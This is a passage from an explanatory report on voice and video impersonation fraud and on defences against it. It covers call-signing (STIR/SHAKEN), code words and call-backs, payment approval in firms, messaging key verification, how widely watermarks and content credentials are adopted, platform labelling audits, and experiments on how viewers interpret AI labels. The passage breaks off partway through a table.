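| August 2026 | 54.8% | 33.8% | 5.7% | 8.0% |

The three levels add up to only about 42% in December and 47.5% in August, and TransNexus does not explain why these sums differ from the totals.

The average combines very different signing rates at large and small carriers. TNS (2026), another vendor, found that the largest US carriers signed 85% of the traffic between them in 2025, and gave 93% of those signed calls an A. Smaller carriers signed 17.5% of the traffic between them. TNS (2024) reported the same 85% for the large carriers in 2023, so they made no visible progress in two years. TransNexus draws on hundreds of phone companies, and TNS analyses over 1.5 billion call events a day. But their customers are not a random sample of the network, and both vendors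 sell products to carriers that are worried about robocalls.

Most of the missing signatures probably disappear in transit. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls by internet protocol, and older equipment cannot carry the signed token. According to Adei and colleagues, carriers usually end a call at their boundary and start a new one on the other side for billing and routing, which often strips the token even between modern networks. If any carrier on the route drops the token, the call arrives unsigned, and the United States has more than 7,300 carriers. TransNexus suspects that some carriers deliberately route calls over old equipment to hide that they signed them.

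Engineers approved a workaround in 2021, in which a carrier stores the token in a shared database and the last carrier retrieves it. The workaround is still in early deployment, and it gives outside companies a readable record of who is calling whom. Adei and colleagues propose an encrypted replacement.

National rules do not apply to carriers abroad. In Japan, about 80% of fraud calls in the first half of 2025 came from other countries (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026, *Robocalls*). A domestic carrier that receives such a call can usually give it only a C-level attestation.

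### Robocalls with valid signatures

Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 of the Biden robocalls with an A, the highest rating available, after a customer simply certified that it was entitled to use the numbers. A listener's carrier that checked the signature would have found it valid.

Carriers other than Lingo have also given illegal calls an A, the highest attestation level. The FCC cites an industry filing which found that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or the next level, B. The ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls in TransNexus's data gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed in August 2026.

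Calls with an A are still less likely to be robocalls. In the August figures, 1.6% of them were, compared with 3.8% of calls with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. But of every 1,000 incoming calls, 338 had an A and only 80 had a C, so there were about five robocalls with an A and six with a C. A carrier that trusted every A would therefore let through well over a third of the signed robocalls. Robocalls used to make up a larger share of the lower grades. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* reported in 2023 that they were about a quarter of calls with a B and a third of those with a C, though the two sources may not count robocalls in the same way.

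Altwlkany and colleagues, who work for the communications company Infobip, conclude that the system has "frankly, not been effective". They cite the average of 2.56 billion robocalls a month that Americans received in 2025, the most in six years. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because some robocalls are legal, a robocaller who uses a properly assigned number breaks no signing rule, and nobody knows how many spoofed calls there would have been without signatures. The bankers' figures are stronger evidence against the system, because an A is supposed to rule out spoofing of a bank's number.

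On 20 May 2026 the FCC proposed that a carrier could give an A only if it had assigned the number to the customer itself, or if the customer presented a certificate from the company that had. A general promise like the one Lingo accepted would no longer be enough. The proposal would also ban carriers from assigning the wrong level on purpose, selling a higher one, or accepting unsigned calls over internet connections, and would require them to investigate the companies that send them traffic.

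The FCC has adopted rules on which internet phone companies can obtain US numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. Bode (2026) reports in *shaken/stir* that 16 groups oppose another FCC plan, which would make carriers record customers' addresses and government identification numbers.

Even if the FCC's proposal works perfectly and every A is correct, a fraudster can still buy a phone, ring a mother in her son's cloned voice and claim to have borrowed it from a friend. The call correctly receives an A because the carrier knows its customer and the number belongs to that customer. As with the camera pointed at a screen, a valid signature does not prevent the deception. Fraudsters can also feed calls into a mobile network through a SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards, and TNS reports that these calls receive an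 A too.

Signing makes it harder for an impostor to display the son's number or the bank's, and it helps investigators trace a call to the carrier that let it in. Signing would help more if a missing signature were suspicious, but almost half of all calls currently arrive without one. Calls made inside WhatsApp or Zoom, like those in the large corporate frauds, do not pass through the signing system.

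### Code words and calling back

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* borrows a principle from network security and proposes that people treat whatever they see or hear as possibly fake until they have verified it. Few families could live like that, so it is more realistic to verify only requests that involve money, passwords or secrecy, whoever seems to be asking.

The usual advice to families is to agree on a code word. ThePrint recommends one for sensitive conversations, along with calling back on numbers verified in advance. A cloning model can copy a voice but cannot supply a word that has never appeared in a recording or a post. A code word costs nothing and works equally well however good the clone is. It is unclear how many families have one or how often one has stopped a payment, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning.

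Code words can fail. A son who agreed on one three years ago may have forgotten it, especially if he really has been in an accident. A fraudster can avoid the question by having the "son" sob for a few seconds before a "lawyer" takes the phone. A frightened parent may give the word away by asking whether it is right. Personal questions are a poor substitute, because software can collect the name of a school or a dog for a few cents. A family needs to decide beforehand what to do when the caller does not know the word. The sensible response is to hang up and call back, because refusing all help would be cruel if the emergency were real.

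A parent who gets a call from someone claiming to be their son can check by calling the son back, because a fraudster usually does not control the son's phone. The parent has to use a number they already had, since the caller may offer a different one. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* proposes automating part of this check. The receiving phone would send a challenge to the number on its screen, and only a phone with that number could answer. In a demonstration, the method worked on all three types of phone network, including the older ones that lose STIR/SHAKEN tokens. It would not expose a fraudster calling from his own number.

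Calling back also helps against frauds that may involve no AI. In Hong Kong's "guess who I am" scams, a caller pretends to be a relative or friend who urgently needs money for bail or medical treatment. 香港中通社's *香港警方打擊電話騙案拘61人涉騙款3000萬港元* (2026), a news agency's account of a police briefing, reports 1,385 such cases from January to May 2026, up 93% on a year earlier, with losses of HK$95 million. It does not mention cloned voices. Yau's *Hong Kong police arrest 61 in crackdown on phone scams* (2026) reports that most of the 54 cases police solved in the same operation were of this type. These scams have long worked without voice cloning, and a parent who calls the real son defeats them whether or not the caller has cloned his voice.

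Pressure is the main obstacle. The caller may beg the mother to stay on the line or not to tell anyone. Her son may not answer when she calls him because he is on a plane, and a fraudster who has read his posts may have chosen that moment. She can then try his flatmate or another relative, but she has to be willing to keep someone who sounds like her injured son waiting.

Calling back is also harder if the victim does not know the person the fraudster is impersonating. In May 2026, the Singapore Police Force's *Footage from Zoom video conference involving impersonation of senior government officials* described a fabricated meeting about the Strait of Hormuz. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, Singapore's president and foreign officials appeared to attend, and the fraudsters had altered parts of the video with AI. One victim lost at least US$3.8 million, according to the South China Morning Post's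 *How a victim lost US$3.8 million in Singapore deepfake Zoom scam*. A business owner has no saved number for the prime minister and would have to find a government switchboard independently, then persuade someone there to check.

### Approving payments in a firm

Firms, unlike families, can make the check compulsory. Two Singapore cases show the consequences of checking late or not at all.

The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a fraud against the finance director of a multinational company. On 24 March 2025 he received a WhatsApp message about a restructuring from someone posing as the chief financial officer. A supposed lawyer then called him, stressed confidentiality and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. The next day he joined a Zoom meeting with a deepfake of the chief executive, and the day after he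 transferred more than US$499,000. He became suspicious only on 27 March, when the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million.

In April 2026, someone posing as the chairman of a Singapore-based firm's headquarters called the firm's chief executive on WhatsApp and told him to take charge of an acquisition and arrange the funding. Fintech News Singapore reports that the company transferred US$36.3 million between 13 and 17 April. Both that outlet and IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) report that the chief executive checked with the real chairman only after the transfers. Neither account establishes whether the fraudsters cloned the chairman's voice.

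| Fraud | Apparent source of the instructions | Amount paid | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, January 2024 | Finance chief and colleagues on video | US$25.6 million | Contact with headquarters |
| Singapore, March 2025 | Finance chief, lawyer, chief executive on video | US$499,000 | A second, larger request |
| Singapore, April 2026 | Chairman, by WhatsApp call | US$36.3 million | A check with the real chairman |

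In two of the three cases, contact with the real company or person exposed the fraud at once, but that contact came after the payment. These cases don't measure how often call-backs succeed, because a firm that calls back in time loses nothing and is rarely reported on. The cases do show how fraudsters discourage call-backs. A secret transaction gives the employee a respectable reason not to consult anyone, and a signed non-disclosure agreement makes consulting someone feel like a breach of contract. The supposed lawyer also seemed to provide independent confirmation, but the fraudsters had introduced him.

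Requiring two people to approve each large payment helps only if the second person checks the request separately. If a fake deceives each approver one time in five, and their judgments are independent, it gets past both one time in 25. If the second approver asks the first whether the request is genuine, the rate stays close to one in five. The second approver should therefore call the supposed source of the instruction on a known number rather than rely on the first approver's account of a video meeting.

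The rule also has to apply to senior executives. In the April 2026 case the fraudsters deceived the chief executive, and a finance clerk who receives an urgent order from the real chief executive has little reason to suspect a fake. A firm can partly protect the clerk by stating in advance that no legitimate payment is exempt from the procedure, and that nobody will be punished for delaying one to verify it, even if a genuine deal has to wait an hour.

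Acting quickly after a mistaken transfer also matters. The finance director in the 2025 case alerted HSBC quickly, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong secured all the money within two days of the transfer. In the 2026 case, police seized US$9.7 million in Singapore, but about US$26.5 million had already been moved to Hong Kong. If banks held unusual payments to new recipients for a day, firms would have time to make the verification call they should have made earlier. Whether banks want to do this depends partly on who bears the loss.

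### Verifying keys in messaging apps

Encrypted messaging apps can provide something close to signed origin for a live conversation. Each person's phone holds a private key, and the app's server distributes the matching public keys. Whoever controls the server could hand out a false key and then read messages or impersonate one side. Two people can rule this out by meeting to compare a short code that their phones compute from both public keys. If the codes match, later messages and calls in that conversation come from the same phone or account, and the app can warn them if a key changes. Signal, WhatsApp and iMessage offer this comparison, which Apple calls Contact Key Verification.

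The check would not have stopped the false chairman from opening a new WhatsApp account with a stolen photograph. That account would have its own valid key, and the app would encrypt its messages and calls like any others. The victim is protected only if he notices that the call did not come through the conversation he had already verified. People get new keys when they replace their phones, so many warnings about changed keys will have harmless causes, and users may learn to dismiss them. The check also cannot detect someone using a stolen, unlocked phone.

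Key verification is therefore most useful as a way to call back. A mother who doubts a call can message her son in a chat they have already verified in person, and a finance director can do the same with the chief executive. Firms can get a similar benefit in video meetings by admitting only people signed in with a company account, so that someone impersonating the finance chief would appear as an outside guest. A fraudster can still claim to have lost his phone and to be writing from a new number. Because people often say this truthfully, the recipient still has to reach the real person some other way before sending money.

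## How much media carries a mark that anyone can see

A mark on a photograph or video works only if several companies cooperate. The maker of the camera or generator has to add it, publishers and platforms have to keep it, and an app has to show it to the viewer. Researchers have measured most of these steps and found that marks on authentic media fare much worse than marks on AI-generated media.

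### Cameras and phones that sign

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to sign its pictures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Dream machine* (2026) lists professional models from Sony, Nikon and Canon that can now also sign pictures. Before such a camera signs anything, the photographer may need a certificate or an employer that subscribes to the maker's service. There seems to be no public count of the photographers who use the feature.

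Phones matter more, since they take most of the world's photographs. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel 10 signs every picture taken with its camera app. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reports that Google will extend signing to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. Samsung's Galaxy S25 also attaches Content Credentials, but Android Authority describes them as a feature for pictures generated or edited with the phone's AI tools. PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025) objects that this does only half of the job, because it leaves out verifying real photographs.

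Apple's Reference Image can verify real photographs, but only if the owner turned the mode on beforehand. Gregory adds that the phone deletes the "digital negative" 30 days after Apple produces the signed picture, unless the owner saves it. People seldom know in advance which of their pictures someone will dispute. A photojournalist may leave the mode on all day, but a bystander who photographs an arrest probably won't think to turn it on. Of these phones, only the Pixel 10 signs ordinary photographs by default.

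### Manifests on news sites

The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, measures how many pictures still have a manifest when they reach readers. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) describes a crawler that visits a list of news sites around the world once a month and downloads the lead image from up to 20 recent articles on each. It ignores smaller pictures, which publishers may strip of metadata to save bandwidth. The lead image is also the one most likely to have come from a photo agency with its metadata intact, so the sample should overstate how often publishers' pictures keep their metadata.

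In July 2026 the crawler found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 images on news sites, or 0.22%, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026). That figure overstates how many news photographs had one. OpenAI, which makes an image generator, had signed six of the 15, the IPTC itself four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any of them, although a manifest signed by Adobe's software can contain a camera's manifest as an ingredient.

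IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that the share had risen to 0.54% by 1 November, or about 40 of 7,350 images from 477 sites. That is more than double the July figure.

Because the crawl collected only published files, it cannot show whether a publisher deleted the manifest or the camera never made one. Photographers and agencies have embedded captions and credits in their files for decades, yet 89.3% of the images in the September crawl contained no metadata at all, which suggests that deletion is common. Only 7.7% listed a credit or copyright holder, compared with 8% in a similar study from 2018. Much of the loss happens when a publisher's software, or the network that delivers its pictures, resizes an image and discards everything except the pixels. A signed photograph that passes through the same software will also lose its manifest. Even if every camera began signing its photographs,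 most readers would notice no difference until publishers changed how they process pictures.

Publishers can change whether their images keep metadata. *USA Today* had no credits in its images in 2019, but between 74% and 95% of its lead images had them in 2026. Over four crawls in 2026, however, nine publishers started keeping metadata and eighteen stopped.

Supporters of signing tend to cite membership and adoption. Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports more than 6,000 members and new products, including a Sony video camera that signs what it films. IPTC reports that Ukraine's public broadcaster signs its journalism and that a Japanese broadcaster has used C2PA in production for a year. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes a trial that the British government began in October 2026 on some of its own content. These are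 real commitments by organisations that impersonators like to copy, but membership and trials do not show how many signed files reach anyone.

### Generators that mark their output

AI companies have marked far more media. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google had put its SynthID watermark into more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026. These figures are hard to interpret because nobody knows how much synthetic media is unmarked.

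In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) audited 50 widely used image systems. They made at least two images with each, using one prompt for a PhD student and another for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files, the documentation and any public code for machine-readable marks. They found marks in 19 systems (38%), five of which marked only some of their images.

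Eight of the ten systems from large companies that run their own models added a mark, compared with only 11 of the other 40, which were mostly apps and websites built on somebody else's model. Many of those 40 used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which supply a watermarking program with some of their models, yet no watermark was found in most of the resulting pictures. Twelve systems wrote metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark, with Google's Gemini doing both. Nine systems put a visible notice on the picture, but five of those let the user remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. An impersonator could get an unmarked picture from 31 of the 50 systems without knowing how to remove a watermark.

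The present share is probably higher. Laws in California and the EU have required marks on much AI output since August 2026, though the EU allows a grace period for older systems. SynthID has also spread beyond Google. The chipmaker Nvidia adopted it in 2025, and in May 2026 Google (2026) named OpenAI, the Korean internet company Kakao and ElevenLabs as further partners. ElevenLabs is the most relevant of these to impersonation because its service produced the fake Biden. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) records that the company began adding SynthID to images on 19 May and to supported audio on 31 July, and extended its provenance work to text in the EU on 5 October. Apple (2026) has promised support for SynthID on its phones. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal.

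A smaller test suggests that the best-known tools now usually mark what they generate. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) generated 17 pictures and videos with ten popular tools in September 2026 and found machine-readable marks in 15. They did not test the many lesser-known apps that had done so badly the year before.

### Labels on social media

A platform can read the mark when a user uploads a file and show viewers a label. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* tested this by uploading one video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, that carried a manifest marking it as AI-generated. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight platforms deleted the manifest. Only YouTube added a disclosure, placing the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open.

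A larger test that month had results similar to those from the single video. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

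Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues then uploaded their 17 files in September, but only the eight videos to YouTube. The table shows the share each platform labelled.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
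| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |

Every platform in Indicator's audits except Instagram improved between October and March. Instagram's jump by September is too large to be due to chance, but the two tests used different generators and the later one was small, so calling Instagram the best platform now would be premature. The September total was 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%.

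Many of the failures in March happened because generators and platforms handled the standard field for recording that AI made a picture differently (IPTC, 2026). Meta wrote the field into ordinary photo metadata, whereas Google and OpenAI wrote it into a C2PA manifest, in two different versions of the format. Instagram appeared to read only the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only the manifests. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's version. A picture from Meta's generator could therefore get a label on Instagram and none on LinkedIn, even though nobody had tampered with it. The IPTC recommends that generators write the field in both places, which would take little effort.

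Platforms still delete most of the metadata after reading it. When Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect. Engineers designed watermarks for this situation, and here they worked. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files. If somebody saves a labelled video from another platform and posts it elsewhere, the watermark may be the only signal left, and the next platform may not have a detector for it.

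A label may also be hard to find. Among 10,722 posts that the same researchers gathered from four platforms, 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description. Creators themselves had added roughly 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok.

### Deepfakes that other people posted

In all these upload tests, the testers wanted the platforms to notice the marks. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues also examined posts that other people had uploaded. They drew 400 posts at random from searches for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and checked each picture or video for signs of manipulation. They counted 43 deepfakes (11%), using an EU definition that includes realistic fake scenes as well as impersonated people. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a label from the platform's own system. With so few cases, sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere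 from about 20% to 47%, but even 47% is below the 61% for the researchers' own uploads.

The median deepfake in the sample, which included some found by searching for AI-related words, had 160,000 views. Labels were more common on posts from those searches, perhaps because people who advertise their use of AI are also willing to label it.

The researchers could count only the fakes they recognised. Five other posts carried an AI label, though the researchers had found no clear evidence of AI in them. Unless the platforms were mistaken, the labels identified fakes that trained observers had missed, which is the best argument for using labels.

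Earlier audits of posts found in searches had similar results. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), by the research group AI Forensics, found labels on only about half of the synthetic imagery on TikTok. The people who posted the imagery had added most of those labels.

### Detectors open to the public

If a platform shows no label, a viewer can try to check the file directly. This is simplest for a photograph that still has its manifest. Google tells users of its Photos app to open the picture, tap "More" and then "About", and scroll down to a section on how it was made. To check for a watermark, the viewer usually needs a detector from the company whose generator made the file.

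In August 2026 Indicator and the human-rights organisation WITNESS looked for such detectors at thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ElevenLabs, as well as HeyGen and Synthesia, which make talking avatars of people. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector, although new laws had just begun to require one. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

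The EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, compared several of these tools and found that most recognise only their own company's output. OpenAI's tool checks images and audio but not video. Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own pictures after Reuters had cropped them. Google's tool failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. This was a single trial, but it suggests that a watermark may not expose a signed photograph of a screen.

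Companies that use the same watermark may still have separate detectors. OpenAI uses Google's SynthID, but at launch its checking tool covered only OpenAI's content, and the EBU describes Google's tool as limited to content made with Google AI. Somebody with a suspicious clip of unknown origin may therefore have to upload it to several sites. Google has made the first check easier by adding SynthID detection to Search, with Chrome to follow. OpenAI's tool sensibly gives no verdict when it finds no mark.

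### The chance that an unsigned item is fake

How much a viewer should infer from a missing signature depends on how many authentic items have one. Suppose a share *f* of all items is fake, a share *s* of authentic items is signed, and no fake is signed. All the fakes are then unsigned, along with a share 1 − *s* of the authentic items, so the probability that an unsigned item is fake is

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)).

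If 100 of 10,000 items are fake, *f* is 1%. When almost nothing is signed, an unsigned item has about a 1% chance of being fake, so the viewer learns almost nothing from the missing signature. If half of the 9,900 authentic items are signed, 4,950 unsigned authentic items remain alongside the 100 fakes, and the chance is still only about 2%. If 99% are signed, 99 authentic items remain unsigned, and the chance is about 50%.

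A missing watermark works in the opposite direction. If a share *w* of fakes has a watermark that the viewer's detector can read, and no authentic item has one, an unmarked item is fake with probability

*f*(1 − *w*) / (*f*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *f*)).

If *w* is 50%, 50 of the 9,950 unmarked items are fake, so the probability that an unmarked item is fake falls from 1% to 0.5%. The table compares the two cases for the same 10,000 items.

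| Share marked (*s* or *w*) | Chance that an unsigned item is fake | Chance that an item without a watermark is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 50% | 0.01% |

Signing therefore makes unsigned items suspicious only when it is nearly universal. If 0.54% of authentic images are signed, the share of news images that had a manifest in November, a missing signature raises the probability that an image is fake from 1% to only 1.005%. Camera makers cannot solve this problem by themselves, because *s* should count only the authentic items that are still signed when the viewer checks them. If 99% of cameras signed their pictures but platforms deleted half of the manifests, *s* would be about 50% and a missing signature would again be almost no evidence of a fake.

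The share of media that is signed can be high for one source long before it is high for the whole internet. If the British government signed 99% of its videos, and 1% of the videos that appeared to come from it were fake, an unsigned video would have about an even chance of being fake. As with a campaign that signs all its announcements, viewers have to expect the signature, and the channel that carries the video has to preserve it. Signing nearly all of one source's videos is still much more realistic than signing most of the world's photographs, and it would protect some of the people whom fraudsters most often imitate.

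The forged Nikon and Pixel pictures show that it is too generous to assume that fakes are unsigned. A signature is reassuring only if authentic items are more likely than fakes to have one. If 0.5% of authentic items and 1% of fakes carried valid signatures, about 2% of signed items would be fake, twice the average rate. Forged signatures are probably much rarer than that, but while so few genuine pictures are signed, a small number of forgeries would make a signature worthless as evidence.

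For posts about wars or elections, 1% may be too low a starting estimate of the share that are deepfakes. In the sample of 400 posts, 43 (11%) were deepfakes, and 14 of those had platform labels. Without those 14, 29 of the remaining 386 posts (7.5%) were deepfakes. An unlabelled post in these searches was therefore only slightly less likely to be a deepfake than a post picked at random from the whole sample. On an ordinary phone call, a listener learns nothing from a missing mark.

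### How impersonators differ from testers

The watermark formula also treats all fakes alike, which is a serious mistake when some of their makers are trying to deceive. Suppose that 50 of the 100 fakes come from people amusing themselves with a popular app, and that 90% of these have a readable watermark. Impersonators make the other 50 and avoid watermarks so well that only 10% have one. Half of all the fakes then have a watermark, but checking for it catches 45 of the 50 harmless fakes and only 5 of the 50 dangerous ones. The check gives the viewer almost no protection, because an item without a watermark is still a dangerous fake 0.45% of the time, compared with 0.5% before anyone checked.

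Upload audits share this weakness. Testers choose well-known generators, most of which add marks, and post the files soon afterwards without cropping or re-recording them. *The Washington Post* tested platforms with a Sora video that had a manifest. The version of Sora for software developers added neither a manifest nor the visible watermark, so anyone who knew this could have used that version instead. An impersonator can also choose the platform that labels least, or pass the video through one that deletes metadata before posting it on another. A score of 61% on cooperative uploads is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of the share of impersonations a platform would label.

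The audits still help find faults that companies can fix. If a platform misses an untouched file with a standard mark, it will also miss the many fakes whose makers never thought to remove the mark. Some of these fakes deceive people anyway, for instance when a viewer copies a joke video of a politician and reposts it as news. Better labelling could catch many of those copies if the watermark survives the copying and the second platform can read it.

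## How people read labels and credentials

Even when a label reaches viewers, they may overlook it or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Labels and credentials describe where a file came from. Someone watching a clip of a minister taking a bribe wants to know whether the bribe happened, and many people treat information about the file as the answer.

### Whether viewers notice the mark

There seems to be no public count of how often people open a Content Credential or use a public detector. The nearest evidence suggests that many people would not notice a credential in the first place. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, tested the "blue tick" badges that platforms give to verified accounts, and its *User ID verification* (2025) reports that fewer than half the participants noticed them.

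Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, in some versions with a credit or a label. Participants remembered the picture's origin poorly, many who had seen the real photograph thought it was synthetic, and the labels did little to correct them. Believing the picture was AI-generated cut demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality by about 10 percentage points, even when the photograph was genuine.

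Participants in most experiments on labels are told about the labels beforehand, so the results probably overstate the labels' effect on people casually scrolling through a feed.

### Reading "signed" as "true" and "invalid" as "fake"

Feng and colleagues (2023) used funding from C2PA to build an imitation Twitter feed for *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They asked 595 people in the United States and Britain to rate nine images and videos twice on five-point scales. The second time, each item had an icon that opened its C2PA history.

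The history helped with misleading composites, pictures that combined material from several sources. Belief in the claims attached to them fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points. It did not help with misleading claims about unedited pictures, such as a real photograph of a meteor taken from an angle that made the meteor seem to fall into a volcano. Going by the published averages, belief in a false claim about this kind of photograph rose by about 0.2 points once the credentials appeared. The rise is small, but it is what one would expect if people took "signed" to mean "true".

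Broken credentials reduced belief in true claims much more. It fell by 1.24 points when the icon marked a record as "invalid", a larger drop than for the composites' false claims. It fell by 0.45 points when the record was "incomplete", which can happen after an edit in any program that ignores the standard. Some of these changes could come from rating the same items twice, but a comparison between participants avoids that problem. People who saw a genuine news picture with an invalid record lowered their ratings by 1.16 points more than people who saw it with an intact one. Participants nevertheless rated their own understanding of the display at 4.1 out of 5.

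Viewers who interpreted failed credentials the way Feng and colleagues' participants did would have concluded that the Arizona election image was a fake published by an election office. This finding does not seem to have been replicated, although much depends on it.

Later studies have mostly tested intact credentials on news. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed article previews to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Provenance labels made the images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists the study as a candidate for independent replication.

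The BBC's own results were weaker. Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance* quotes a project member who called the effect "primarily neutral", with some indication of increased trust. BBC's *Does provenance build trust?* reports that 83% of 1,200 people trusted the media more after seeing its credentials, but those people had chosen to take part and answered only three multiple-choice questions. Increased trust in a reliable broadcaster does not show that viewers can use a credential to reject an impersonation of that broadcaster.

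### Reading "AI-generated" as "false"

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge the claims in 24 social media posts. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and each half contained six true claims and six false ones. A control group saw no labels. Another group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third group saw labels that were wrong on one in three posts.

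Labels helped a little with the posts they are meant for. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. The study's model coefficients imply that accuracy fell by roughly five percentage points on those true claims and three on those false ones. Overall, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

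That overall loss depends on the mix of posts. A quarter of them paired a true claim with a realistic AI image, which is probably a larger share than ordinary news readers see today. Participants still liked the labels, and 76% wanted them on real platforms, but they did not trust the labels to be complete. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67% reported noticing unlabelled AI images, although there were none.

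Other researchers have found that labels reduce belief in true claims, though not every time. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants assumed that a machine had written the whole article without supervision. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found, in two experiments with 11,044 participants, that labels reduced belief in posts that made true claims.

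By contrast, *It Works When It Works* found that labels on political images changed people's beliefs about who or what had made the images but had no effect on whether they thought the images were true. In a smaller experiment on science posts, with just over 400 participants, the label made false posts more credible and correct ones less credible, The Debrief reports. Based on the larger studies, the best estimate is that labels modestly reduce belief in true claims.

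### Trusting whatever has no label

If a platform labels some AI images, viewers may assume that unlabelled images are authentic. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested this on 877 German Instagram users, who saw twelve posts, six of them with AI images, and judged whether the events shown had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label. The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 9 points on a 100-point scale (0.27 standard deviations). Unlabelled images gained about 2 points (0.057 standard deviations).

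Attempts to find the same effect have had mixed results.

| Study | Material | Effect of labels on unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Instagram-style posts | Slightly more credible |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Political news posts | More credible |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | News posts | False claims with human-made images more credible |
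| *It Works When It Works* | Political images | Close to zero |
| Altay and Gilardi | Headlines | None found |

*It Works When It Works* suggests that its result was near zero because two effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing a label made the unlabelled images look more authentic by comparison, but it also reminded people that fakes exist.

Some extra trust in unlabelled posts is reasonable. Half the posts in the German experiment were AI-made, but three of these were labelled, so only a third of the unlabelled posts were AI-made. A viewer who knew these proportions should have gained far more than 2 points of confidence. The extra trust went mainly to authentic images, though the study was too small to establish this firmly. Relying on the absence of a label is dangerous mainly because impersonators avoid labels. Explaining the system to viewers may not help much. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking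 Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), earlier research on fact-checking labels found that the extra trust persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy.

### Fakes that influence people who know they are fake

For impersonation, the most worrying result concerns viewers who read the warning correctly. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) filmed an actor playing a fictional local official who admits in a bar to taking a bribe, and made a deepfake of the same scene. In the second of three experiments, 275 Americans watched one of the videos and rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). A comparison group saw a version in which slot-machine noise covered the confession, and gave an average rating of −0.29.

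| Warning before the video | Guilt rating, real video | Guilt rating, deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | 1.49 | 0.73 |
| This video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake" | 1.29 | 0.62 |

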